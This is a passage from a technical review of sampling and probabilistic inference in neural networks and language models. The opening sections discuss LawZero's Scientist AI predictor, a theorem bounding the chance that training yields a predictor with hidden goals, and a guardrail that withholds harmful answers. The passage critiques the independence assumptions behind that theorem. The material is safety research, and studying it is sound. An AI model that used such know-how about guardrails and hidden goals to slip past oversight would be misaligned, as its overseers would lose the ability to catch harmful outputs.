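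In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a design called Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system is meant to explain and predict without goals of its own, and could check actions that other AI systems propose.

### What sampling still does in the 2026 predictor

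The latest version comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that receives a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and outputs a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The target is the posterior probability of $y$ given $x$ and a fixed dataset.

The dataset separates facts from claims. If a website states that a drug works, the dataset records only that the website said so. Whether the drug works is a separate, hidden statement, and the network has to estimate its probability from all the relevant evidence. The researchers intend this to stop the network from imitating what people say, including the goals they express.

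The predictor can answer in two ways. In the direct mode, one run of the network gives the probability. In the slower mode, a trained sampler called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor draws truth values for them and averages its forecasts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\bigl(y \mid x, z^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $z^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th set of statements with their truth values. Suppose the network gives one step of a proof a 0.8 probability of being true, and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.95 if the step is true and 0.2 if it is false. The conjecture's average probability is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.80$. A program can compute this exactly for one step, but 20 steps have over a million combinations of true and false, so random draws become useful.

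Sampling therefore has a smaller role than in Bengio's earlier essay. The draws help compute the output, a probability that anyone can score against the outcome. The 2026 paper calls the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The direct mode needs no sampling.

### What the safety theorem proves

The safety argument concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor with hidden goals. Training must never reward a predictor for how its answers affect the world. A separate guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of that harm above a set limit.

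The central theorem groups possible predictors by training loss, so that those in a group are about equally far from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If training could raise the share a millionfold, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

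The inequality follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the difficult claims are that $C$ and $R$ are small. The main claims have different standing:

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference among future outcomes that the prior treats alike | Proved | The definitions of the prior and of past and future |
| With more training, the predictor is rarely confident where the posterior is not | Proved | An assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior |
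| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$ | Proved | A requirement that a finite $C$ exists |
| $C$ and $R$ are small | Argued informally | Dangerous errors being coordinated and rare, with nothing in training that favours them |
| Hidden statements mean what people would take them to mean | Assumed | Varied data and the consistency of language |

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot to illustrate the argument for a small $R$. Harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only a fraction $10^{-20{,}000}$ make all 10,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends heavily on that assumption. One set of weights produces all the answers, so a network that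 underestimates the danger of one manipulative message may well underestimate the danger of similar ones. If the errors always occurred together, 1% of predictors would make all 10,000.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous predictor as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem gives no number for this chance, and the paper acknowledges that neither $C$ nor $R$ can be computed directly in practice. Both documents leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of larger agents built around the predictor.

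The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect predictor will approve an answer that leads to it. The researchers must also assume that the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

These proofs concern the probabilities the predictor outputs and the way it was trained. They don't require it to sample, so they would apply equally to a network that computed every answer directly. Sampling could still help to test the argument. Bengio and colleagues suggest using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics to explore predictors with similar training losses and look for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but the search might miss them, so finding none would not prove it.

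## Whether gradient descent produces samples or probabilistic representations

Trained samplers such as GFlowNets match a target distribution because training penalises them for producing answers in the wrong proportions. Ordinary training penalises only wrong or badly scored answers, but some researchers think it produces something Bayesian anyway. One suggestion is that random batches make the weights move as if they were being sampled from their posterior. Another is that a network learns to represent uncertainty internally when it learns to act well on noisy evidence. Only the second suggestion is directly relevant to neural sampling, which requires the network's activity to represent a posterior over the causes of an input.

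### Batch noise around one solution

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step contains random error. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) analysed what happens if the rate stays constant. The weights first move towards a minimum of the loss and then keep bouncing around it. The sequence of weights is a Markov chain with a stationary distribution, which they proposed to use as an approximate posterior.

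A single weight shows how well this works. Suppose that the average loss near the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature. The true gradient is then $a\theta$. If gradients vary between examples with variance $\sigma^2$, a batch of $B$ examples adds an error with variance $\sigma^2/B$. With a learning rate of $\varepsilon$, each step is

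$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \varepsilon a)\,\theta - \varepsilon \times \text{error}$$

Setting the variance before the step equal to the variance after it gives a long-run variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{aB\,(2 - \varepsilon a)} \approx \frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{2aB}$$

The posterior depends on the total loss over all $N$ examples, $\tfrac{1}{2}Na\theta^2$, which makes it a bell curve with variance $1/(Na)$. Training therefore gives a variance that is too large by a factor of

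$$\frac{\varepsilon N \sigma^2}{2B}$$

With 50,000 examples, batches of 128, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the variance is 19.5 times too large, so the standard deviation is 4.4 times too large. A learning rate of about 0.005 would give the right variance, but engineers choose the rate to make training fast and accurate, so they have no reason to pick that value. Many also use momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Mandt and his co-authors derive a formula in which the common choice of carrying over 90% makes the variance another ten times larger.

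With many weights, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. If the gradient noise has a variance of 1 in one direction and 9 in another, the best learning rate, according to Mandt and colleagues, gives the first direction a fifth of the correct variance and the second 1.8 times as much as it should have. They prove that, under their assumptions, rescaling each step by the inverse of the full noise matrix would produce exact posterior samples. For the ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, that matrix would have about 125 trillion entries.

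The analysis assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, that its size is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small and that the loss is shaped like a bowl. In tests on linear regression, the predicted spread closely matched the actual one. Neural networks are a harder case because many changes to their weights don't affect their output, so the loss has flat valleys instead of a bowl shape.

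The gradient noise in ordinary training also has the wrong structure for Langevin sampling. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), ordinary training would act as a Langevin sampler if this noise were equally large in all directions and at all settings of the weights. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) likewise contrasts the independent noise of Langevin training with the more structured noise from batches.

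A common approximation treats the noise variance in each direction as proportional to the curvature. The $a$ in the formula for the long-run variance then cancels, so the weights vary equally in all directions. The posterior, by contrast, has 1,000 times as much variance in a direction with a thousandth of the curvature. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviews several analyses that predict roughly equal variance, one of which also confirmed it experimentally.

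The measured weight distributions of other networks were even further from the posterior. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reports that the weights varied most in the directions where the loss was most sharply curved, across several batch sizes and learning rates. Samples from the posterior would vary most in flat directions, where the data constrain the weights least. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) also concludes that the stationary distribution of training differs from the posterior. It names rescaled steps and added noise as remedies, and methods designed to sample weights use remedies of this kind.

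### Sampling across many training runs

Training might still resemble posterior sampling if each run from a new random start counts as one draw. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing networks' outputs instead of their weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and repeated this a million times with new starting weights. They stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted networks that gave the same 100 labels as the same function.

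Calculating the posterior requires knowing how often random-weight networks that fit the training data give each set of labels. Finding such networks by guessing is impractical, so the paper used a Gaussian process, a formula for the distribution of outputs from very wide random networks.

There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and posterior sampling. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The probability of a shared labelling under one method was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with film reviews, pictures of clothing and several other training algorithms. They conclude that networks generalise well mainly because networks with random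 weights are already more likely to compute simple functions, and that the training algorithm matters less.

This is good evidence about generalisation but weaker evidence about uncertainty, where a factor of ten is the difference between a 5% risk and a 0.5% risk. The trained networks misclassified fewer than two of the 100 test images on average, so the common labellings differed on only a few difficult images. The comparison also reduced every output to a yes or no, which discarded the networks' confidence.

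Scherlis and Belrose (2025) later argued in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. Their simplest counterexample is noiseless gradient descent on a quadratic loss, with starting points drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction. After time $t$, the standard deviation across runs in a direction with curvature $h$ is $e^{-ht}$. For curvatures of 1 and 4, the standard deviations differ by a factor of 20 at $t = 1$ and 403 at $t = 2$. If the prior is nearly flat, the posterior's standard deviations differ by a factor of only 2. Noiseless training therefore concentrates too quickly in sharp directions. Batch noise adds too much variation in those directions, and the two errors would cancel only by coincidence.

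Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that training reaches each broad region of good solutions about as often as the prior suggests, even if it samples badly within a region. They estimated the size of the region of parameter space around a network in which its behaviour hardly changes. This region was smaller for an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly than for a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. But they did not measure how often training reaches each region, and they say more research is needed.

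In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) reject the assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped, and they model training as diffusion through a porous material. They derive that, near a solution, training samples from a tempered posterior (one raised to a power), because some probable parameter settings are hard to reach by training. To test this, they trained many small networks on an artificial dataset and sorted the solutions into clusters. One cluster was more probable under training than under an approximate posterior from Langevin dynamics. Raising the distribution from training to a suitable power made the two agree closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

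The power was chosen partly by checking which value made the theory fit the same experiment, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The theory also assumes that training approaches a steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive algorithms such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Even if the theory is right, uncorrected training runs would still produce networks in the wrong proportions.

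### One finished network is at most one draw

Even if training drew perfectly from the posterior, each run would produce only one sample. As in the blurred scan example, a hospital that trained one network would not know that networks from other runs disagreed with it. Mingard and his co-authors could see the distribution only because they trained a million networks.

A deep ensemble collects several draws, although Sommer and Rügamer note that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. One can also continue a single run at a constant learning rate and save copies of the weights. Mandt and colleagues argue, under the same assumptions as before, that no sampler based on small batches can produce more than one useful sample per pass through the dataset. Practitioners normally lower the learning rate during training and keep only the final weights. Because the long-run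 variance is proportional to the learning rate, lowering it removes most of the variation.

Batch noise also does not produce neural sampling, because it stops when training ends. If an ordinary trained classifier encodes uncertainty, it must therefore do so deterministically.

### Near-optimal estimates from ordinary feedback

A deterministic code might still develop if a task requires the network to take uncertainty into account. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from research on perception. In the simplest task, a network had to estimate an object's position from two noisy cues. Other tasks included tracking a moving object, deciding whether two signals had the same cause, and searching for a target among distractors.

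Each cue came from a group of simulated input neurons, typically 50, with random spike counts. Each neuron responded most to a particular position, and a more reliable cue produced more spikes. The input fed a layer of 200 hidden units, which replaced negative values with zero and fed the output. After each trial, the network received only the true position or category as feedback, and it was never given a probability or a measure of how reliable the cues had been.

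Minimising squared error still favours probabilistic reasoning, because the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the posterior. To compute that mean from two cues, the network has to give more weight to the more reliable one. For classification tasks, the argument about the log score applies, so the best output is the posterior probability of each category.

The trained networks came close to the optimum in all nine tasks, and in most tasks they did much better than models that ignored differences in reliability. They also handled unfamiliar combinations of cue reliabilities. One network trained on just 50 examples in which both cues were equally reliable. When tested on cues whose reliability differed by up to a factor of five in either direction, it shifted its weighting correctly, and its error was 10.9% above the optimum. Networks with random, untrained hidden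 layers did much worse.

Orhan and Ma then tested whether the hidden layer represented uncertainty in addition to the best estimate. They froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues, connected it to a larger network with a third cue and trained only the new parts. To weight the third cue correctly, the larger network needed information about the reliability of the first two, which it could get only from the frozen layer. It performed close to optimally, so the frozen layer had preserved that information. In several tasks, more reliable inputs activated fewer hidden units but activated them more strongly, so the number of active units indicated how uncertain the estimate was.

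The researchers also gave a network the same sequence of trials as a monkey that had learned to sort stimuli into two categories. When they fitted the network's learning rate to the monkey's results, it improved in a similar way and went through similar suboptimal strategies. Human volunteers outperformed the networks, possibly because they had seen examples and heard an explanation of the task beforehand.

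None of these networks is a sampler, because all the randomness is in the input spikes, and the same spikes always produce the same hidden activity and estimate. Orhan and Ma interpret their results as support for population codes, although they think earlier versions of those codes needed unnecessarily specialised circuits.

### Good estimates without a separate code for uncertainty

*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) questions whether the hidden layers had learned to represent uncertainty. The researchers trained networks of the same size on two of the tasks, combining cues and adding two positions. They then trained other networks, called probes, to read information from the hidden layer.

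One probe tried to recover the full posterior, and it succeeded. But a probe can do the probabilistic reasoning itself if the hidden layer gives it the necessary evidence. Haefner and colleagues' objection to calling the retina's activity a representation of a posterior applies here too. The researchers therefore looked for three further properties:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The layer discards irrelevant detail | Reconstruct the input spikes from the hidden activity | Most networks kept nearly all the information about the input |
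| The uncertainty is easy to read | Compare a simple linear probe for the posterior's variance with a more powerful one | Linear probes often did no better than on a copy of the input |
| The code works outside the training range | Train on unreliable cues and test on more reliable ones | The recovered posteriors were not consistently better than ones with the right mean and a fixed width |

One comparison network had a hidden layer that copied the input, and another used a population code designed by hand. Most of the trained networks resembled the copying network. In the position-adding task, some began to discard irrelevant detail early in training but soon stopped.

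The arithmetic of combining cues shows how a network can make good estimates without a separate code for uncertainty. In a simple version of the task, the best estimate is the average preferred position of all the neurons that fired, counting each spike once. Suppose that the first cue produces 30 spikes with an average position of 10, and the second produces 10 spikes with an average of 14. The combined average is

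$$\frac{30 \times 10 + 10 \times 14}{40} = 11$$

The first cue gets three times the weight of the second because it produced three times as many spikes. A network can therefore combine the cues correctly without first computing how reliable each one is. The formula is only approximate at the noise levels in the experiments, but it shows that the input already contains the uncertainty in a form the network can easily use.

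A copy of the input would also pass the frozen-layer test, because the new parts of the larger network could calculate the reliability of the first two cues from the copied spikes. Orhan and Ma's tests of unfamiliar combinations mostly used reliabilities within the range seen in training. A network can handle these combinations by learning a smooth function between its training examples, but that function need not be accurate outside that range.

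The negative result covers only two simple tasks and networks with a single hidden layer. That layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, so it had little need to discard information. A narrower layer or a wider variety of tasks might produce a more compact code. The requirement to discard detail is also debatable, since a layer could keep the original evidence and still use uncertainty correctly. The failure outside the training range is more serious, because it affects whether a user can rely on the network's uncertainty in new conditions.

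### Training a circuit to sample

Ordinary feedback discourages a network from sampling. If the posterior for an object's position has a variance of 4, a network that reports the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 4. Reporting a random draw from the posterior instead doubles the expected error to 8, because the variance of the draw adds to the error. Training on squared error therefore pushes a noisy network to cancel out its noise.

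Training produces a sampler only if the objective rewards the right variation. The recurrent circuit mentioned earlier, whose oscillations resemble those of the visual cortex, was trained with such an objective. Its designers started with a model of image patches much like the one Orbán and colleagues used. Because they had specified the model themselves, they could calculate the posterior over the features for any image.

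The circuit contained excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which raise and lower the activity of the neurons they connect to, and a source of noise whose strength did not depend on the image. Each excitatory neuron's membrane potential represented the strength of one feature. Training adjusted 15 parameters to match the average potentials, their variances and the correlations between neurons to more than 6,000 target values from the posterior for one picture at five levels of contrast. The objective also rewarded fast changes in activity, so that successive samples would soon become independent.

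The trained circuit approximately matched the posterior for these images and for 500 new ones, many with a more complicated structure. It produced a new independent sample every few tens of milliseconds, about ten times as fast as Langevin dynamics for the same posterior.

A second circuit had the same architecture but was trained to match only the posterior means. Its average responses changed with the image, but its variability hardly did, and it had no strong oscillations. This comparison is the most informative part of the experiment, because minimizing squared error also trains a network to output the posterior mean. Noise and recurrent connections did not produce a sampler unless the training objective also included the posterior's variability.

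The experiment's designers calculated the correct posterior and used it as the training target, so the experiment does not show how a brain could learn to sample. Nobody can calculate that posterior for natural scenes, although GFlowNet training shows that a reward proportional to the target probability can be enough to train a sampler. The circuit also represented only 50 features, and the comparison covered averages, variances and correlations, which cannot show whether a sampler visits several separate peaks.

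An ordinary feedforward classifier lacks the noise, recurrent dynamics and generative model that neural sampling needs. Designers can add noise and recurrent connections, and training can adjust both to fit a chosen target. Even without these additions, training on a proper scoring rule encourages good output probabilities, at least for familiar inputs. Training on squared error alone yields only a best estimate, so a designer who also wants the width of the posterior should add an output for the variance and train it with the log score.

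## Whether deterministic components can supply the randomness that sampling needs

All the samplers described so far need random numbers, and the circuit that learned to match a posterior had a built-in source of noise. Trained networks and the arithmetic in ordinary computer programs have no such source. Programs can still sample because a deterministic calculation can produce numbers that behave as if they were random. Simulated networks of deterministic neurons can do this too. Language models come with a random-number routine, yet most fail when a user asks for samples from a simple distribution.

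### Pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator stores a number, called its state, and applies a fixed rule to get the next one. The first state is the seed. A toy generator might multiply its state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again. Dividing each number by 16 gives evenly spread fractions between 0 and 1 in a scrambled order.

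The accept-or-reject step of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm uses fractions like these. To accept a move with probability 1/9, a program takes the next fraction and accepts if it is below 1/9. In the factory example, the chain always moves from "sound" to "faulty" and moves back with probability 1/9. If the chain starts at "faulty" and uses the toy generator, it spends 14 of the next 16 steps at "faulty" and then repeats itself exactly. Its estimate therefore settles at 0.875 instead of the target's 0.9, and running the chain longer doesn't correct the error.

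Practical generators have far more states than the toy generator. Python's default one repeats only after $2^{19937} - 1$ numbers, which no program will ever reach. The convergence theorem for Markov chains assumes truly random numbers, which these generators don't produce, so users rely on statistical tests that look for patterns in the output. Correct frequencies are not enough, because a generator can have them and still be predictable. The toy generator alternates between odd and even numbers, so a program that treated odd numbers as heads would get exactly 50% heads, but anyone could predict each toss from the one before.

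Other fixed rules turn these fractions into draws from any distribution that a program can describe. For a bell curve, the program finds the value with the given fraction of the curve's area to its left, so 0.025 becomes a value 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. This method can supply the noise for Langevin dynamics.

MCMC on a computer normally runs on deterministic parts. Two runs with the same starting point and seed produce identical samples, which helps programmers find errors. A program that must produce different samples each time needs a new seed from another source, such as the computer's clock.

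### Neurons that supply each other's noise

In a sampler made of spiking neurons, the randomness can come from the firing rule or from the voltages. Masset, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2022), in *Natural gradient enables fast sampling in spiking neural networks*, derive both versions from one network. The current sample is a weighted sum of recent spikes, so each new spike moves it. At every step, the algorithm picks a neuron at random and proposes that it fire. For a bell-shaped target, an approximate Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the spike with probability

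$$\min\bigl(1,\; e^{V_j - T_j}\bigr)$$

where $V_j$ is the neuron's membrane potential and $T_j$ is its firing threshold.

Both quantities grow as the variance of the target shrinks, so the rule becomes less random. If a neuron is 0.5 below its threshold when the variance is 1, it accepts a proposed spike with probability 0.61. That probability falls to 0.007 at a variance of 0.1 and to almost zero at 0.01. In the limit of zero variance, the neuron fires whenever its voltage exceeds the threshold, as deterministic model neurons do. A network with this deterministic rule can still sample from a wide distribution, but only if noise enters through the voltages, as in Langevin dynamics.

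That noise could come from other neurons. In *Stochasticity from function*, Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2018) point out that individual neurons respond almost deterministically to their inputs, and that randomness in the connections between them largely averages out. They began with a spiking sampler in which random background spikes bombard every neuron. They then replaced these with spikes from other samplers, each drawing from its own distribution.

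Spikes from working neurons are not ideal noise. A neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike, so very active neurons fire at regular intervals, which makes the neurons they connect to respond too sharply. Two neurons with the same background inputs also share some of their noise, which acts like an extra connection between them. Dold and colleagues show that adjusting the connection strengths can correct both problems, and that a simple learning rule finds the adjustments.

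In simulations of 100 networks of six neurons each, with no source of noise, the typical Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's samples and its target after learning was 0.00106, compared with 0.00105 for networks that received independent background spikes. On a physical chip with some faulty neurons, 15 networks of four neurons reached a divergence of 0.040, compared with 0.025 with external noise and 1.18 before training. These targets are small, since six on-off neurons have only 64 possible patterns. Larger networks without noise classified handwritten characters correctly 91.5% of the time, close to the 94.0% for the conventional models they copied.

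Chaos is another way to get noise from deterministic neurons. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If a difference of 0.0001 doubles at every step, it exceeds 0.8 after 13 steps, so an observer who knows the state only approximately soon cannot predict later states.

In *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, Terada and Toyoizumi (2024) trained a recurrent network to judge which of five directions an object was in, using two sets of noisy sensory neurons. The network had one output neuron for each direction. Only one was active at each step, and over 200 steps each was meant to be active in proportion to the posterior probability of its direction. Training used random disturbances to find better weights. The researchers then switched the disturbances off, which made the network deterministic.

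The trained network closely matched the Bayesian posteriors for many different inputs. It became chaotic during training, as its errors fell. A tiny change to its initial activity then sent it along a completely different path but hardly changed the share of time it spent on each direction. Similarly, giving an MCMC program a new seed changes the sequence of samples but hardly changes how often each value appears over a long run.

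Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024), in *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, replaced the noise source of an image generator with a chaotic, randomly connected network. The overall strength of the connections controlled how fast the images changed. A generator trained at a strength of 4 also worked at 2 and 8 without further training, and its images changed more slowly at 2 and faster at 8. Noise in single neurons is harder to control and tends to average out when a neuron sums many inputs.

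These simulations show that a network of predictable neurons can produce the variability that sampling needs, provided that its connections give that variability the right size and structure. This answers one objection to neural sampling, that individual neurons may be too predictable to sample. The simulations don't show that the brain samples or that its variability comes from chaos. In the experiment by Terada and Toyoizumi, the training signal also required the correct posterior, which a brain would not have.

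### How a language model draws a token

A language model's random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator outside the network, in the routine that draws each token. The routine can sample accurately from the network's probabilities, but those probabilities may not be the ones the user asked for. If a user wants the answer A 70% of the time and the model answers immediately, the network has to give the token "A" a probability of 0.7.

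Reasoning before the answer complicates this. The probability of answering A is then a sum over all the texts the model might write:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sum_{\text{texts that end in A}} P(\text{text})$$

By the time the model reaches its answer, the preceding text may have made one choice almost certain. A choice's overall probability is an average over the texts the model might write first, weighted by how likely each text is. Little in ordinary training would make this average equal the probability the user requested.

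Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested this with a security patrol. On each of 1,024 separate calls, they instructed a model to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. Inspecting all four with equal probability limits the attacker's success rate to 75%, the lowest a defender can achieve. Against three Gemini models, the attacker succeeded 96.6%, 99.9% and 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C on 70% of calls and server B on 30%, and almost never inspected A or D.

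Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without any reasoning, and looked at the probability of each digit before sampling. The base version of OLMo 3, trained only to predict text, gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The later reasoning version gave 3 a probability of 69%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar change. This fits the earlier point that training for reward removes randomness from a policy, although these comparisons don't show which part of the later training was responsible.

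Near-uniform digits are also an easy target. They don't show that the base models could follow a request for unequal probabilities.

### Tests of sampling on request

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. When each draw came from a separate call, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The eleventh passed on only one, a coin flip with a 70% chance of heads.

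The test was not especially strict, since a share of heads between about 66% and 74% would have passed for that coin. The median error was 31 percentage points, roughly what a model would get by always answering heads.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same pattern across a range of probabilities. When they asked for "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the maximum had almost no effect.

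Newer models still have this problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt named two letters and gave the probability with which the model should choose each, using nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. With reasoning but no random-number tool, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Foster did not test these companies' most capable models, but the Gemini results from the patrol task suggest that a larger model is not enough to solve the problem.

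Models do better when they can see their earlier draws. When Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers in one response, the best model passed 6 of the 15 tests and the median model passed one. Seeing earlier draws lets a model correct its proportions as it goes, but these corrections make the draws depend on one another. Foster asked models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, with a 50% chance of each, while seeing their previous choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12 of 48. Like the toy generator, Gemma 4 produced each outcome at the right frequency but too predictably.

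*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the token probabilities behind such lists. Some models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave nearly all the probability to one number at each step, but the favoured number changed often enough that the list's proportions were roughly right. Others, including GPT-4o, gave probabilities closer to the requested ones. When the requested distribution was nearly uniform, the two groups' lists were about equally accurate. A list with the right proportions is therefore weak evidence that the model sampled each item from the requested distribution.

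These errors matter in practice. When Zhao and colleagues asked for multiple-choice medical questions with the correct answer spread evenly across positions A to D, GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time, so a student who always guessed C would do better than chance. When models wrote descriptions of people whose heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the actual standard deviation was between about 1 and 6 centimetres.

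### Where the failure lies

Models often fail to sample from a distribution even when they can state it correctly. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which a fragment of genetic code matches two genes equally well. Previous fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, so assigning new fragments to A 40% of the time preserves the proportions. All five models worked this out but almost always chose B.

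Language models can also convert a random number into a sample from a requested distribution. Gu, De and colleagues gave models a random fraction along with the distribution. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the fraction by seven to get 4.47, rounded down to 4, and chose the colour at position 4, counting from zero. For a bell curve with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, it converted 0.025 into −24.96. Of the six sizes of Qwen3 tested, those with at least 4 billion weights passed the test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the bell curve.

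Models can even carry out a pseudorandom generator's arithmetic. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time without running the code. But when models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so their results were biased again. These experiments show that the failure lies in generating the random number. A model may be unable to do this even if it can describe a distribution and convert a given random number into a sample from it.

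Changing the temperature can't fix this, because the network's probabilities are wrong before sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Heads would remain the more likely result at every temperature.

### Supplying the number from outside

The simplest remedy is to give the model a random number and have it convert that number into a sample. Many models can get a random number by running code, but the number may not vary between calls. In experiments by Gu, De and colleagues, Gemini models wrote code that called Python's random-number function without setting a seed. Separate calls kept producing the same result, probably because the system that ran the code started from the same seed every time. Telling the models to take the seed from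 the clock helped, but only Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction reliably, while Gemini 2.5 did not. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

Gu, De and colleagues suggest a tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues the same pseudorandom sequence. They did not test one, but Foster's experiment comes close. It gave models a tool that returned a fresh random fraction on request. The table shows how far the frequencies of their choices were from the requested probabilities, on average, in percentage points:

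| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Even a perfect sampler would show some error, because each probability was tested on only 120 or 480 choices. With the tool, all six models did about as well as a perfect sampler. Without it, they did no better than always choosing the likelier letter, which gives an average error of at least 15.4 points.

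The tool is less effective when the model has to decide that it should act randomly. Foster also had the models play a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. In equilibrium, one of the players should choose each of two actions half the time, no matter how large a prize that player gets for winning with one of them. When the prize was largest, models without the tool chose that action in at least 95% of replies. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

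With the tool available, Haiku used it in nearly every game, and its choices came close to equilibrium. Gemini used it in only 38% of games when the prize was largest, and Gemma 4 in 7% when the prize was raised. In many replies, the models calculated the right mixture but then argued for one action. An opponent who had studied previous games could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. If the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends stating them in the prompt as well as providing the tool.

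### Getting the number from the model itself

A model without a tool can still use the random draws that produce its text. Misaki and Akiba (2025) propose a method in *String Seed of Thought* in which the model writes a random-looking string and then applies a fixed rule to turn it into an action. They report that the frequencies of the actions come close to the requested probabilities, especially with highly capable models.

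The method may seem doomed, since models are bad at choosing random seeds, but a long string can combine many weak sources of randomness. Suppose a model writes a string of 0s and 1s, and each digit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. The rule is to choose A if the number of 1s is even and B if it is odd. With $n$ digits, the probability of A is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.9)^n}{2}$$

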